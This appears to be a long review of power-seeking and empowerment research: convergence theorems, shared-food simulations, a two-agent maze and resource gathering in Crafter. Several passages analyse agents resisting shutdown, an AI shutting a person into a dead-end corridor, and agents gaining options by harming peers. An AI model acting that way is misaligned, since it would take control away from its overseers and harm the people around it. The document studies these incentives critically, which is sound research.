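Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the idea of convergent goals on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Sia assigns a value to every possible course of history. Gallow treats these values as independent random numbers with the same average, each as likely to fall a given distance above it as below. A means counts as convergent if Sia's probability of choosing it is greater than an equal share, which is one in three when there are three options.

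Sia is equally likely to choose either of two courses of action, but biases appear when there are more than two. If the values follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. The expected value of an unpredictable act is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to be near the middle, and an act of middling value is seldom the best one available.

Sia is also more likely to make choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose it will be offered a different prize on each of ten days and has to take exactly one. Taking the first prize is best only if Sia values it more than each of the other nine, so there is a nine-in-ten chance that it waits.

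Gallow finds no comparable bias towards survival, better technology or resources, and concludes that we shouldn't think Sia is more likely than not to acquire resources. That depends on what Sia would have to give up to get them. If Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk.

An agent biased towards choices that allow more choices later may also risk losing those later choices. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many plans play at least once, so Sia will probably play.

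An agent rewarded for empowerment could be even more reckless. If the safe option left it alive but with no more choices to make, it would earn no reward there, just as if it were dead, so it would have to keep playing to earn anything. But if life after the game offered at least as many options as the game, the agent would take the safe option at once.

The obvious reply to Gallow is that none of these decisions includes an action like acquiring a resource, which takes time now and makes later actions more effective. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but we want to know how the best plan is likely to begin. With the coin on the floor, there are five plans: leave the coin, take it and keep it, or take it and buy one of the three items. Four of the five begin with taking the coin, so there is an 80 per cent chance that the best one does.

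The bias towards predictable results can work against this. Suppose the shop hands over one of the three items at random instead of letting Sia choose. If the values follow a bell curve, the chance that the best plan begins with taking the coin falls to about 65 per cent, which is still better than even. Gallow's result shows that no bias towards resources holds in every decision, and that we have to know what a resource does before we can say anything about the odds that an agent will acquire it. The result doesn't set an upper limit on those odds.

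### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney looks for a definition of power that would let us predict which of two positions an agent with unknown goals will choose. In this framework, each thing the agent can do produces a lottery, a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. A position gives more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney makes this precise in four ways.

| Ordering | Position A gives more power than position B if | An agent with random goals chooses A |
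|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | more often than B |
| Interiority | B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range, so A extends them in every direction | almost certainly |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | at least as often as B |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | more often than B |

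Tarsney suggests that gaining an all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or computing power, could satisfy interiority. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. A poor agent can make any one of them 50 per cent likely, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. A rich agent can make any one of them 60 per cent likely, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. Being rich therefore gives the agent a better chance of getting whichever outcome it prefers.

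Gallow objects that power an agent can get without giving anything up is valuable only in the sense that free birthday candles are, and we don't expect superintelligent machines to collect those. Tarsney replies that an agent will give something up to reach a position that ranks higher by interiority. In the example, to become rich, an agent that cares about only one of the outcomes would accept up to a one-in-six risk of losing all chance of that outcome.

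A reward for options gives the same ranking here, since empowerment is 0.09 bits for the poor agent and 0.21 bits for the rich one. A position that includes all the lotteries of another has at least as much empowerment, for the same reason that a larger stock does under free disposal.

Real choices are rarely like this, because most close off some possibilities while opening up others. Taking the coin rules out the outcome in which it stays on the floor, so neither inclusion nor interiority applies. Permuted inclusion does apply, but it guarantees only that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to take the coin as to leave it.

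Tarsney also proves that no ranking can cover every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally prefers the first position, because it can rule out the outcome it dreads. An agent that cares about achieving only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance is one half instead of one third. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict the choice.

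Empowerment is 0.42 bits in the first position and 0.21 bits in the second, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would always choose to rule an outcome out. By Tarsney's result, we can't use this ranking to predict what agents with other goals will usually do. An agent could face the same kind of choice between a stockpile that guards against one disaster and a machine that helps with one ambition, and agents rewarded for empowerment might gather different things from agents with other goals.

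Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain almost complete control over what happens. An agent with that much control could choose nearly any lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes), so most agents would want it unless they were already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The theorems have much less predictive value in a world with many competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

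### Dreamland

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues have at best shown that agents would resist shutdown, not that they would go on to gather resources. One could argue that an agent must take resources to keep its options open and to stop people from using those resources against it. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that getting rid of people might also close off options, because there would be fewer agents to interact with. In any case, an agent that values options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. One could also argue that seeking POWER is dangerous in itself. But having POWER means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those might be harmless, such as saving the whales or drinking green tea.

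Thorstad's most original objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in a single step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

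Suppose there are three ordinary rooms where the agent could stay and 97 states in Dreamland. If every state has a different reward, the best one is in Dreamland in 97 per cent of the possible arrangements of rewards. Thorstad argues that if defenders of the theorem accept that agents would enter Dreamland, we can easily avoid the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are much alike, they admit that we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of states, and then we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state either.

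Defenders can reasonably reply that the goals people are likely to give an agent concern the outside world, and few of them distinguish one sheep from another. If all 97 states share the same reward, Dreamland counts as a single outcome and is the best of the four only a quarter of the time. Shutdown is also a single outcome, so the argument that agents avoid it still holds. But this reply requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed to need no such knowledge. The same question arises for resources, since an agent whose goal treats ten keys no differently from nine has no reason to pick up the tenth.

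Empowerment counts every outcome the agent can tell apart, whether or not anyone would want it, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would count the states of Dreamland just as it counts the patterns of the worthless light switches. Inside Dreamland it would have 6.60 bits of empowerment if it could distinguish all 97 states. With a one-step horizon it would go in, because from the hall outside it can reach at most five outcomes: the three rooms, the entrance to Dreamland and the hall itself. With a horizon of two or more steps it would stay in the hall, where it has 6.66 bits because it can still choose the rooms as well as any state in Dreamland. It doesn't gather resources in either case.

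Thorstad also objects to counting rearrangements at all, because an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to their options, most rearrangements of their values would favour a crime, but they would be no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly accept the point. They write that some rearrangements are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage bad behaviour.

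How much this objection matters depends on how well training instils the values designers intend, which none of these theorems models. An agent trained to maximize empowerment exactly has a single known reward function, so there is no range of reward functions to count. To predict its behaviour, we have to work out which states in its environment have the most empowerment.

### Power as a means and as the reward itself

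Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that both kinds of agent end up seeking power. They study AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so they work with Self-AIXI, which learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every plan. They argue that Self-AIXI seeks power partly to secure future reward, as Turner and colleagues hold, and partly because its learning process maximizes empowerment.

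The second part of the argument relies on variational empowerment, an estimate that learning systems use because true empowerment is hard to compute. Hayashi and Takahashi derive the relation

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between the agent's policy and the optimal policy

As the agent learns, its policy approaches the optimal one and the gap shrinks to zero, so variational empowerment rises. They conclude that an ideal agent also maximizes empowerment.

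This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the agent has 3 bits of empowerment in its current location and the gap is 1 bit, so the estimate is 2 bits. Closing the gap raises the estimate to 3 bits, but the agent still has the same options, and nothing in the relation makes it move to a place with more of them. If the only reward were inside the locked vault, an optimal agent would go in and stay there, and both the gap and its empowerment would be zero.

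Hayashi and Takahashi's argument is stronger for an agent that gets an explicit bonus for empowerment. If two regions offer the same immediate reward, an agent that maximizes only that reward might be indifferent between them, while one with the bonus prefers the region where it has more control. They describe this as power-seeking that needs no outside goal, which is fair if power means control. However, their model has no separate term for resources, they report no experiments, and the region where the agent has more control may have fewer resources.

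The two motives can also conflict. An agent that wants a lamp takes the coin from the floor and spends it. If we also reward that agent for two-step empowerment, it has a reason to leave the coin there, because taking the coin lowers its empowerment and buying the lamp reduces it to zero. If the bonus is large enough, the agent would never pick up the coin.

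## What do empowerment-maximizing agents do with a scarce shared resource?

The theorems about power-seeking describe one agent at a time, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will gather resources at the expense of others. In an early experiment, Guckelsberger and Polani (2014, *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*) simulated three agents that shared one food supply and chose every action to maximize empowerment. The agents ate freely when food was plentiful and often left some behind when it was scarce. They couldn't store food, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have hoarded it.

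### Three agents and one pool

The pool holds at most 12 units and grows by a fixed amount before each turn. The three agents take turns in a fixed order for eight rounds. On its turn, an agent either consumes two units or idles. An agent that consumes is satisfied until its next turn. If a satisfied agent idles or finds fewer than two units, it becomes "in need". If an agent already in need does either, it dies. All the agents start in need, so they have to consume on their first turn and then at least every second round.

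Each agent observes only its own condition and the level of the pool. It knows the rules and calculates its empowerment over a horizon of one to ten rounds. It then takes the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment at its next turn.

To look ahead, an agent has to assume how the other two will behave. Guckelsberger and Polani had it assume either that its peers are greedy and eat on every turn, or that they are parsimonious and eat only as often as they must. The agent models parsimony as a 50 per cent chance of eating on each turn. If its predictions are wrong, it corrects them slowly, changing a probability by 0.1 at a time.

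Scarcity compares the food available with what three greedy agents would eat:

scarcity = 1 − (starting pool + total growth) / 48

The 48 comes from three agents each eating two units a round for eight rounds. If the pool starts empty and grows by two units a turn, it supplies all 48 and scarcity is 0. A full pool that grows by one unit a turn supplies 36, so scarcity is 0.25. A full pool that never grows supplies 12, so scarcity is 0.75.

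### When there is plenty

If the peers are greedy, nothing is random, so we can count outcomes. At zero scarcity, the pool gains six units a round and the peers eat four. The pool stays level if the agent eats. If the agent idles, the pool rises by two units a round until it reaches the cap.

Suppose a satisfied agent finds two units in the pool and looks two rounds ahead. It can end up satisfied with two units in the pool (by eating twice), in need with four (by eating and then idling), satisfied with four (by idling and then eating), or dead with six (by idling twice). These four outcomes give 2 bits of empowerment. A full pool stays at 12 units whatever the agent does, so only three outcomes remain (satisfied, in need or dead), which give 1.58 bits. Looking further ahead adds no outcomes when the pool is full, but when it holds two units there are eight outcomes over four rounds and eleven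 over six. These correspond to 3 and 3.46 bits, the maximum values Guckelsberger and Polani report.

Empowerment therefore falls as the pool fills up, entirely because of the cap. Without the cap, the agent would have the same number of outcomes from any pool of two units or more. Three of the eight outcomes over four rounds are also odd things to value, since they are deaths that differ only in how much food is left.

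Guckelsberger and Polani's agents prefer to eat when their horizon is two rounds or more. Eating keeps the pool down and the agent satisfied, and a satisfied agent has more choices because it can skip a meal without dying. In the two-unit example, eating leads to a state with four outcomes and idling to one with three. With a one-round horizon, a satisfied agent has two outcomes next turn whether it eats or idles, so it has no preference. Guckelsberger and Polani call the preference for eating risk-seeking, because a low pool leaves no margin if the peers eat more than expected.

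### When food runs short

At a scarcity of 0.25, the pool gains three units a round while greedy peers eat four, so it shrinks by one unit a round if the agent idles and by three if the agent eats. Empowerment rises with the pool's level, because a fuller pool gives the agent more rounds in which it can still choose. A satisfied agent at a full pool has ten possible outcomes over four rounds. At an empty pool it has one outcome at any horizon, because the pool recovers too slowly for the agent to eat in time.

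Suppose the pool holds four units and a satisfied agent looks one round ahead. If it eats, one unit will be left at its next turn, so it won't be able to eat and will have 0 bits of empowerment. If it idles, three units will be left and it will have 1 bit, because it can choose whether to eat. The agent therefore idles.

Guckelsberger and Polani describe this strategy as risk-averse, since the agent prefers a fuller pool. That preference doesn't always outweigh the advantage of staying satisfied. With a full pool and a two-round horizon, eating leads to a state with four outcomes and idling to one with three, so the agent still eats. With a five-round horizon, eating leads to a state with three outcomes and idling to one with five, so it idles.

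Saving works here because each peer eats two units a turn no matter how much the agent leaves, so the two units the agent doesn't eat are still in the pool at its next turn. But a rival could take the whole coin on the floor, so a patient agent had to take it first.

At a scarcity of 0.75, the pool doesn't grow. Even if the pool starts full, an agent that expects greedy peers foresees that, whatever it does, it will be dead and the pool empty after five rounds. Its empowerment is therefore zero at horizons of five rounds or more.

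A short horizon can be just as bad. Suppose an agent in need looks one round ahead and the pool holds six units. If it eats, its peers eat the other four units. The agent will be satisfied, but with the pool empty it will become in need again whatever it does, so its empowerment will be zero. If it idles, it dies, and its empowerment is also zero. The agent therefore has no preference between eating and idling, and sometimes idles and dies, whereas an agent rewarded for each unit it consumed would eat. Guckelsberger and Polani found this "suicidal" behaviour with a one-round horizon whenever the pool held fewer than seven units.

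### Expecting the others to hold back

If the agent expects parsimonious peers, it no longer knows whether they will eat zero, two or four units between its turns, so the level of the pool is weaker evidence of what the agent itself did. This usually lowers empowerment, but the agent also expects the food to last longer, which matters more when food is scarcer.

| Scarcity | Change in pool per round if the agent eats or idles (greedy peers) | Maximum bits with greedy peers, horizon 4 and 6 | Maximum bits with parsimonious peers, horizon 4 and 6 |
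|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or +2 | 3 and 3.46 | 1.95 and 1.73 |
| 0.25 | −3 or −1 | 3.32 and 3 | 2.14 and 2.1 |
| 0.75 | −6 or −4 | 1 and 0 | 1.81 and 0.64 |

At zero scarcity, the agents still mostly eat, but they become indifferent when the pool is high because it will soon be full whatever they do.

At 0.25, empowerment is highest at a middle level of the pool. On average the peers now eat two units a round, so the pool rises by one unit if the agent idles and falls by one if it eats. From the middle, the agent can raise or lower the pool. Near the top, the cap makes some outcomes identical, and near the bottom there may not be enough to eat. The agent eats when the pool is high and idles when it is low, a strategy that Guckelsberger and Polani call mixed. With a longer horizon, the agent starts saving at a higher pool level because it foresees the shortage earlier.

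At 0.75, agents with a horizon of more than three rounds eat only every second round from the start. As the horizon grows, their empowerment declines smoothly towards zero instead of vanishing, so they are less likely to become indifferent between living and dying.

### Who survives

In a second experiment, Guckelsberger and Polani measured how many of the three agents survived. They ran each combination of 27 scarcity levels, eight horizons and the two assumptions about peers 50 times, for a total of 21,600 simulations.

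The share of agents alive after eight rounds dropped suddenly at a scarcity of 0.47. At that level, the pool starts with two units and grows by one before each turn. The first agent finds three units and eats two, the second finds two and eats both, and the third finds only one and dies on its first turn, whatever the others planned to do later. If the pool starts with three units, all three agents can eat in the first round and then survive by eating every second round.

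Over the full eight rounds, the two assumptions about peers made little difference to survival. After four rounds, agents that expected parsimonious peers had survived much more often than those that made the other assumption at scarcities above 0.47. At a scarcity of 0.75, all three were still alive at that point, even with a one-round horizon. The full pool holds six meals, enough for each agent to eat in the first and third rounds. But an agent needs four meals to last eight rounds, so at most one could survive all eight.

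The scarcity measure adds the starting pool to later growth, but an agent that needs to eat now can't wait for food to grow. More agents can therefore be alive at half-time with a scarcity of 0.75 than with 0.47, even though less food is available in total.

Guckelsberger and Polani conclude that empowerment-maximizing agents behave roughly as one would expect of rational individuals with purpose-built goals, eating freely when food is plentiful and holding back when it is scarce. Their results at low scarcity fit this conclusion. At high scarcity, the agents' behavior depends heavily on what they assume about each other, and looking further ahead can make them give up sooner. Guckelsberger and Polani suggest matching how far ahead an agent looks to how long it could survive.

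### What a private store would change

The agents can eat from the pool or leave food in it, but they can't take food away for later. The closest they come to storing food is being satisfied, which lasts for only one missed meal. A resource reward based on food eaten would make them eat at every opportunity, but they still couldn't hoard any. The agents that Guckelsberger and Polani observed saved food by holding back from eating it, which left it where the others could also reach it.

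A private larder could reverse that result. Suppose the pool has two units of food left and won't grow, the peers are greedy, and a satisfied agent looks one round ahead. If the agent eats or idles, the pool will be empty at its next turn and its empowerment will be zero. If it instead moves the two units into a larder that only it can open, it will be in need at its next turn but can choose whether to eat, so its empowerment will be 1 bit. It therefore stores the food. This would be accumulation, although an agent whose larder already held enough for the whole horizon would have less reason to add to it.

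### Other agents as noise

Later research on groups has mostly left out food and studied how agents interfere with each other's movements. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the other agents' actions as extra noise on each agent's channel. The formula for a single motor then gains a term J, the disturbance from everyone else:

E = ½ log₂(1 + P / (N + J))

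Suppose an agent's power P is three times the sensor noise N. Its empowerment is then 1 bit when no other agent is acting. If the other agents' actions add a disturbance equal to the sensor noise, its empowerment falls to 0.66 bits, and if the disturbance is twice the sensor noise, it falls to 0.5 bits. Each agent's best mix of actions depends on what the others do, so the method updates the agents in turn until none can gain by changing its own mix alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

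The first test used two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent turned its own hinge and observed only its own angle. When one agent had a much stronger motor, it usually swung upright and stayed there, and the tendon held the weaker agent down. When the motors were about equally strong, both agents could swing upright together. Each then had high empowerment, though generally less than an agent that dominated a much weaker partner.

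Motor strength is not a resource in the sense used here, because the agents don't use it up and can't get more of it. But these results suggest that if they could buy stronger motors, each would have a reason to become stronger than the other.

In the second test, 125 agents moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Without any reward, they soon all moved in the same direction, and each agent's control over its own heading declined. When each maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that maximized the number of different views they could reach formed flocks that held together and moved in one direction. The choice of observed variables can therefore change a group's behaviour, as it changed what a single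 agent did with a coin.

The agents can also maximize another agent's empowerment. When one pendulum agent did this for its partner, the partner could get upright even though its motor was too weak to do it alone. In a flock of 100 agents that all maximized one leader's empowerment, the followers gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. They moved in the same direction, and the leader moved against them.

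### POWER with two agents

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured POWER for two agents in a maze with 31 open cells. One agent represents a person and the other a powerful AI system. The person first learns the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moves at random. The AI then learns the best response to each of the person's policies, which stay fixed because Harris and Suo assume that AI learns much faster than people do. The two agents' goals are statistically independent.

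Harris and Suo then compared the POWER of both agents across all 961 pairs of positions. The correlation was −0.54 with a discount factor of 0.1 and −0.32 with a discount factor of 0.99, so pairs of positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The person had less POWER when the machine stood at a junction than when it stood in a corridor, even though the two could pass through each other.

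A rule against sharing a cell changed both figures to −0.45. This was an improvement for short-sighted agents, because both had more POWER when they stayed out of each other's way. For far-sighted agents, it made the conflict worse. The machine had the most POWER where it could shut the person into a dead-end corridor, and the person had much less POWER there. This effect appeared abruptly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

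The conflict depends partly on how Harris and Suo define goals. They attach a random reward to each pair of positions, so each agent's reward depends on where the other stands. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the two could pass through each other, neither could affect the other, and the correlation across the 961 pairs would be zero. If the rewards were the same but the agents couldn't share a cell, the person would still lose POWER in a blocked corridor, but the machine would gain from blocking it only if the person might otherwise get in its way.

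Harris and Suo call their results existence proofs that fall far short of a systematic study. The maze contains nothing to consume or store, and both agents pursue random goals instead of POWER. If an agent were rewarded for empowerment and observed the person's position, it might gain from standing where it could close the corridor, since it could then choose between more futures. As with the light switches, it might never need to close the corridor to get this benefit.

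### When one agent's options cost another's

Stavrianos, working under Turner's mentorship, showed that in a game where one side can gain only what the other loses, total power is fixed only if everyone plays well. A player's POWER here is the best average reward it could get, over its possible goals, if the others kept to their current strategies. In any game where the rewards always add up to a constant, the players' POWER adds up to at least that constant, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium.

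Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match, while the second wins it if they don't. If both always show heads, either could guarantee itself the point by playing its best response, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a point, so the total is 1. Better play removes mistakes that the other player could have exploited. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get more capable, but the theorem assumes complete conflict from the start. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards would be at the other extreme, each with as much POWER as if it controlled everyone's actions.

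Scarcity can give an empowerment-maximizing agent a strong reason to harm its peers, if it is able to. Suppose a satisfied agent looks four rounds ahead, and the food pool holds six units and doesn't regrow. With two greedy peers, the agent has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is zero. If both peers were dead, it would have seven possible outcomes, or 2.81 bits of empowerment. Guckelsberger and Polani's agents could harm each other only by eating the shared food, and the researchers name direct interaction between agents as their next step.

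When food is plentiful, the same agent has more options with its peers alive. At zero scarcity with two units in the pool, it can reach eight outcomes over four rounds, because its peers keep the pool below its cap. Without them, the pool would fill up and the agent could reach only three outcomes. At a scarcity of 0.25, an agent that skips a meal to protect its own options also leaves more food for everyone else.

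An agent can sometimes gain options without using up anything that others need. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) points out that when an agent rebuilds its surroundings to raise its own empowerment, a similar agent that later takes its place benefits too. A group of such agents might improve their world together, as insects build a hive. This depends on the agents having similar bodies. A staircase helps every agent that can climb, but a pit dug by an agent that can easily climb out could trap one that can't. Agents that share a space can also get in each other's way without competing for a resource. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues found that an assistant serving one user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated gridworlds, depending on the set-up.

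## Do empowerment-maximizing agents gather resources in richer environments?

Most of the worlds described so far had at most one kind of resource, such as food or blocks, and so few states that a computer could work through every outcome. The prediction that empowerment leads agents to gather resources is more interesting in richer worlds, where wood can become a pickaxe and a pickaxe gives access to stone. Until recently, researchers couldn't test it there because they had no workable way to calculate empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues trained agents to maximize an estimate of empowerment in a survival game, and the agents collected materials and made tools. This is the best evidence so far that an option-keeping reward can lead to gathering, but the researchers measured the agents' options only by what was in their inventories, which made some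 gathering likely from the start.

### Why exact empowerment doesn't scale

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires the probability of every outcome of every sequence of actions. With N actions, a horizon of K steps and S states, the computation grows in proportion to Nᴷ × S². An agent with 17 actions has 1.4 million possible sequences of five steps and two trillion of ten. The number of states can grow even faster. If the agent sees the world as a 20 × 20 image of black and white pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) possible images. The agent usually doesn't know the probabilities either, so it has to learn them from experience.

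Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with an estimate that can't be too high. They start from the information that the later state S′ gives about the actions A:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The last term is the uncertainty about the actions that remains once we know the result. To calculate it, we would need the true probability of each action sequence given each result. Mohamed and Rezende instead train a neural network, the decoder, to guess the actions from the states before and after them. If q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions the agent really took, the estimate is

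H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(A | S′, s)

This estimate never exceeds the true mutual information, and equals it when the decoder's probabilities are correct. For example, the robot on the slippery floor has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the room it steers towards, which gives it 0.53 bits of empowerment. When the robot ends up in the left room, a correct decoder assigns a 90 per cent probability to it having steered left, and the estimate is also 0.53 bits. A decoder that assigns 70 per cent gives an estimate of 0.36 bits, and one that assigns 99 per cent gives 0.32. Making the decoder's probabilities more accurate therefore raises the estimate towards the true value.

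This is a variational approximation, which replaces an unknown distribution with an adjustable one and improves the fit. It alternates between training the decoder and shifting the mix of actions towards sequences that the decoder can identify from their results. The computation required grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

In grids with up to 400 states, the estimates closely matched the exact values. Mohamed and Rezende then used the method in worlds too large for the exact calculation. In one, a locked door separated two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In another, the agent built a wall to keep lava out of a corridor. These agents looked only five steps ahead, and the world with the door had only one key to collect.

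The method did less well when Ji and colleagues tried it on a simulated four-legged robot. Training was unstable, and the robot hardly moved. No code was available, so they rebuilt the method from its published description, and differences from the original implementation may explain part of the failure.

### Counting skills

The method in *Scaling Empowered Agents* trains two policies. The first, the skill policy, learns many different behaviors, or skills. Each skill has a label, a list of numbers (16 in the survival game). The agent draws a label at random and follows that skill for the rest of the episode. A classifier then compares the state in which the skill began with a later state to predict the label. The skill policy earns more reward when the classifier predicts correctly, so training makes the skills easier to tell apart by their results.

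The score is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, divided by the probability of drawing that label at random. With eight equally likely skills, a classifier that always identifies the right one scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it can only narrow the choice to four, it scores 1 bit. The average score from a given starting state can't exceed the empowerment of that state, for the same reason that Mohamed and Rezende's estimate can't. The average score measures effective empowerment, which can't exceed potential empowerment.

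The second policy, the empowerment policy, receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to reach states from which the agent could carry out many distinguishable skills. To limit computation, the method averages over only eight random skills at a time.

In each episode of the survival game, the empowerment policy acts for the first 100 steps, and one random skill takes over for up to 900 more. This trains the skills in the places the empowerment policy reaches. When Ji and colleagues instead trained both policies from the usual starting position, the empowerment policy unlocked few achievements.

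### Achievements in Crafter

The game is Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of *Minecraft* that Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). Each episode has a new random map of 64 × 64 cells, with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player has to eat, drink and sleep, and zombies and skeletons attack it. It can collect saplings, wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds. It can use wood to build a crafting table and, next to the table, make a wooden pickaxe, which it needs to collect stone. It can then use stone to build a furnace. To collect diamonds, it needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. Hafner lists 22 achievements, such as collecting each material, making each tool, eating a cow and defeating a zombie.

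Ji and colleagues used a faster version of the game and gave their agents no reward for achievements. After about a billion training steps, the agents unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic method after the same amount of training. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes that earlier method, which rewards an agent for reaching states from which its future is hard to predict. In Hafner's original tests, agents acting at random scored about two points per episode and human experts about 14, where a point is roughly one achievement.

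The result for the new method is an average over five training runs, each tested in 128 new worlds, so luck is unlikely to explain it. But it counts what the agent did in both parts of the episode, and the skill policy had nine times as many steps as the empowerment policy. So we can't tell from the seven or eight achievements how much an agent gathers when it is only trying to reach states with many options.

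The reward also wasn't a strict estimate of empowerment for most of the training. The classifier's score is a true lower bound on empowerment only after subtracting a correction term, which discourages the agent from exploring. Ji and colleagues therefore left the term out for the first 600 million steps and phased it in over the next billion, so at a billion steps it was at only 40 per cent of full strength. Agents trained with the full correction throughout unlocked far fewer achievements, while those trained without it unlocked more than nine, but without the correction the scores weren't a lower bound on empowerment. Some of the gathering may therefore come from the added incentive to explore.

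The number of achievements also does not measure how many resources an agent holds. An achievement counts once per episode, so an agent that collects one piece of wood gets the same credit as one that collects fifty.

### Materials, tools and houses

Ji and colleagues illustrate one episode in which the empowerment policy collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword. They then ran several skills from that point. Across these runs, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace, slept and defeated an enemy. In other episodes, agents gathered many different materials, and early in training they built "houses" of plants and tables around themselves when enemies appeared at night.

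The table and the sword are good evidence against a simple resource drive. Making either one uses up wood, so an agent rewarded for each piece of wood it held would have a reason not to make them. An agent with an empowerment reward has a reason to build a table because it can make new things beside it. The block-moving agent made a similar trade when it used its only block to bridge a stream of lava.

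The agents also learned to dodge and kill enemies, as we would expect, because a dead agent has no options. Ji and colleagues compared them with an agent that earned one point for every step it stayed alive. That agent learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting, so the crafting isn't just a by-product of avoiding death. Ji and colleagues describe this difference but give no figures for it.

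In all of Ji and colleagues' environments, estimated empowerment rose while the empowerment policy was acting and fell once a skill took over. They describe this as accruing power and then spending it. This fits the idea that resources are a means to something else, but the researchers, not the agent, set the time of the switch. The empowerment policy earns reward only for having options, so it would have no incentive to hand over to a skill that used them up. In the shop with apples and pears, an agent with the same kind of reward never bought anything.

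These examples all come from one training run. Ji and colleagues show similar buildings from the other four runs but don't say how often agents built them.

### What the choice of inventory builds in

In Crafter, Ji and colleagues computed empowerment over 12 features of the agent's inventory, which matches the game's six materials and six tools. The agent could use information about the rest of the world to choose its actions, but the classifier received only the inventory as input. They limited it this way because, if the observed variables had included health, hunger and thirst, the agent could have gained empowerment by controlling their exact levels, for example by learning a skill that lowers its own health.

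This is a sensible reason, but the choice means that walking to the other side of the map doesn't count as an option if the agent's inventory stays the same. Only different combinations of materials and tools count, so an agent that never gathered anything would have almost no empowerment. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agent would have gathered materials if other kinds of options had counted too.

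The choice might also explain the houses. Placing a table uses wood and planting uses a sapling, and the classifier can detect both changes in the inventory. A skill that placed many tables could therefore earn reward even if the tables didn't keep zombies out.

Results in two other environments depend heavily on the observed variables. In one, a four-legged robot called an ant shares a closed arena with a ball. In the other, a robot gripper can move three cubes.

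| Environment | Observed variables | What the empowerment policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and ball | all 42 features, including the ant's joints and the ball | walks to the centre and stays there | walk off in different directions |
| Ant and ball | the ball's position | walks to the ball | kick the ball in different directions |
| Gripper and cubes | the cubes' positions | moves in close behind the cubes | knock the cubes in different directions |
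| Crafter | the inventory | gathers materials and makes tools | mine, build and make more tools |

The ant had the same body and arena in both cases, but it went to the centre when all 42 features counted and to the ball in the other case. The 42 features included the ball's position, so the ant could have gained some control over the outcome by going to the ball, but it apparently had more control over its own body from the centre. An agent in Crafter might similarly spend its time in a central clearing if its position counted as well as its inventory, though Ji and colleagues don't report that experiment.

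Estimated empowerment can also rise without any useful behaviour. When Ji and colleagues gave the ant a more flexible classifier, the estimates for all 42 features went up, but the ant covered less of the arena and ended up further from the centre. The classifier could probably recognise skills from tiny differences in posture. To limit this, the standard method adds random noise to the classifier's input states, which makes small differences less useful for telling skills apart.

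### Variety and quantity

Measuring options by the inventory encourages an agent to gather materials but not necessarily to hoard them, because wood beyond what the agent could use within its horizon doesn't raise its empowerment. Hafner doesn't mention a limit on how much of each material a player can carry. If there were one, a full inventory would leave the agent with fewer options, as the full box of coins did.

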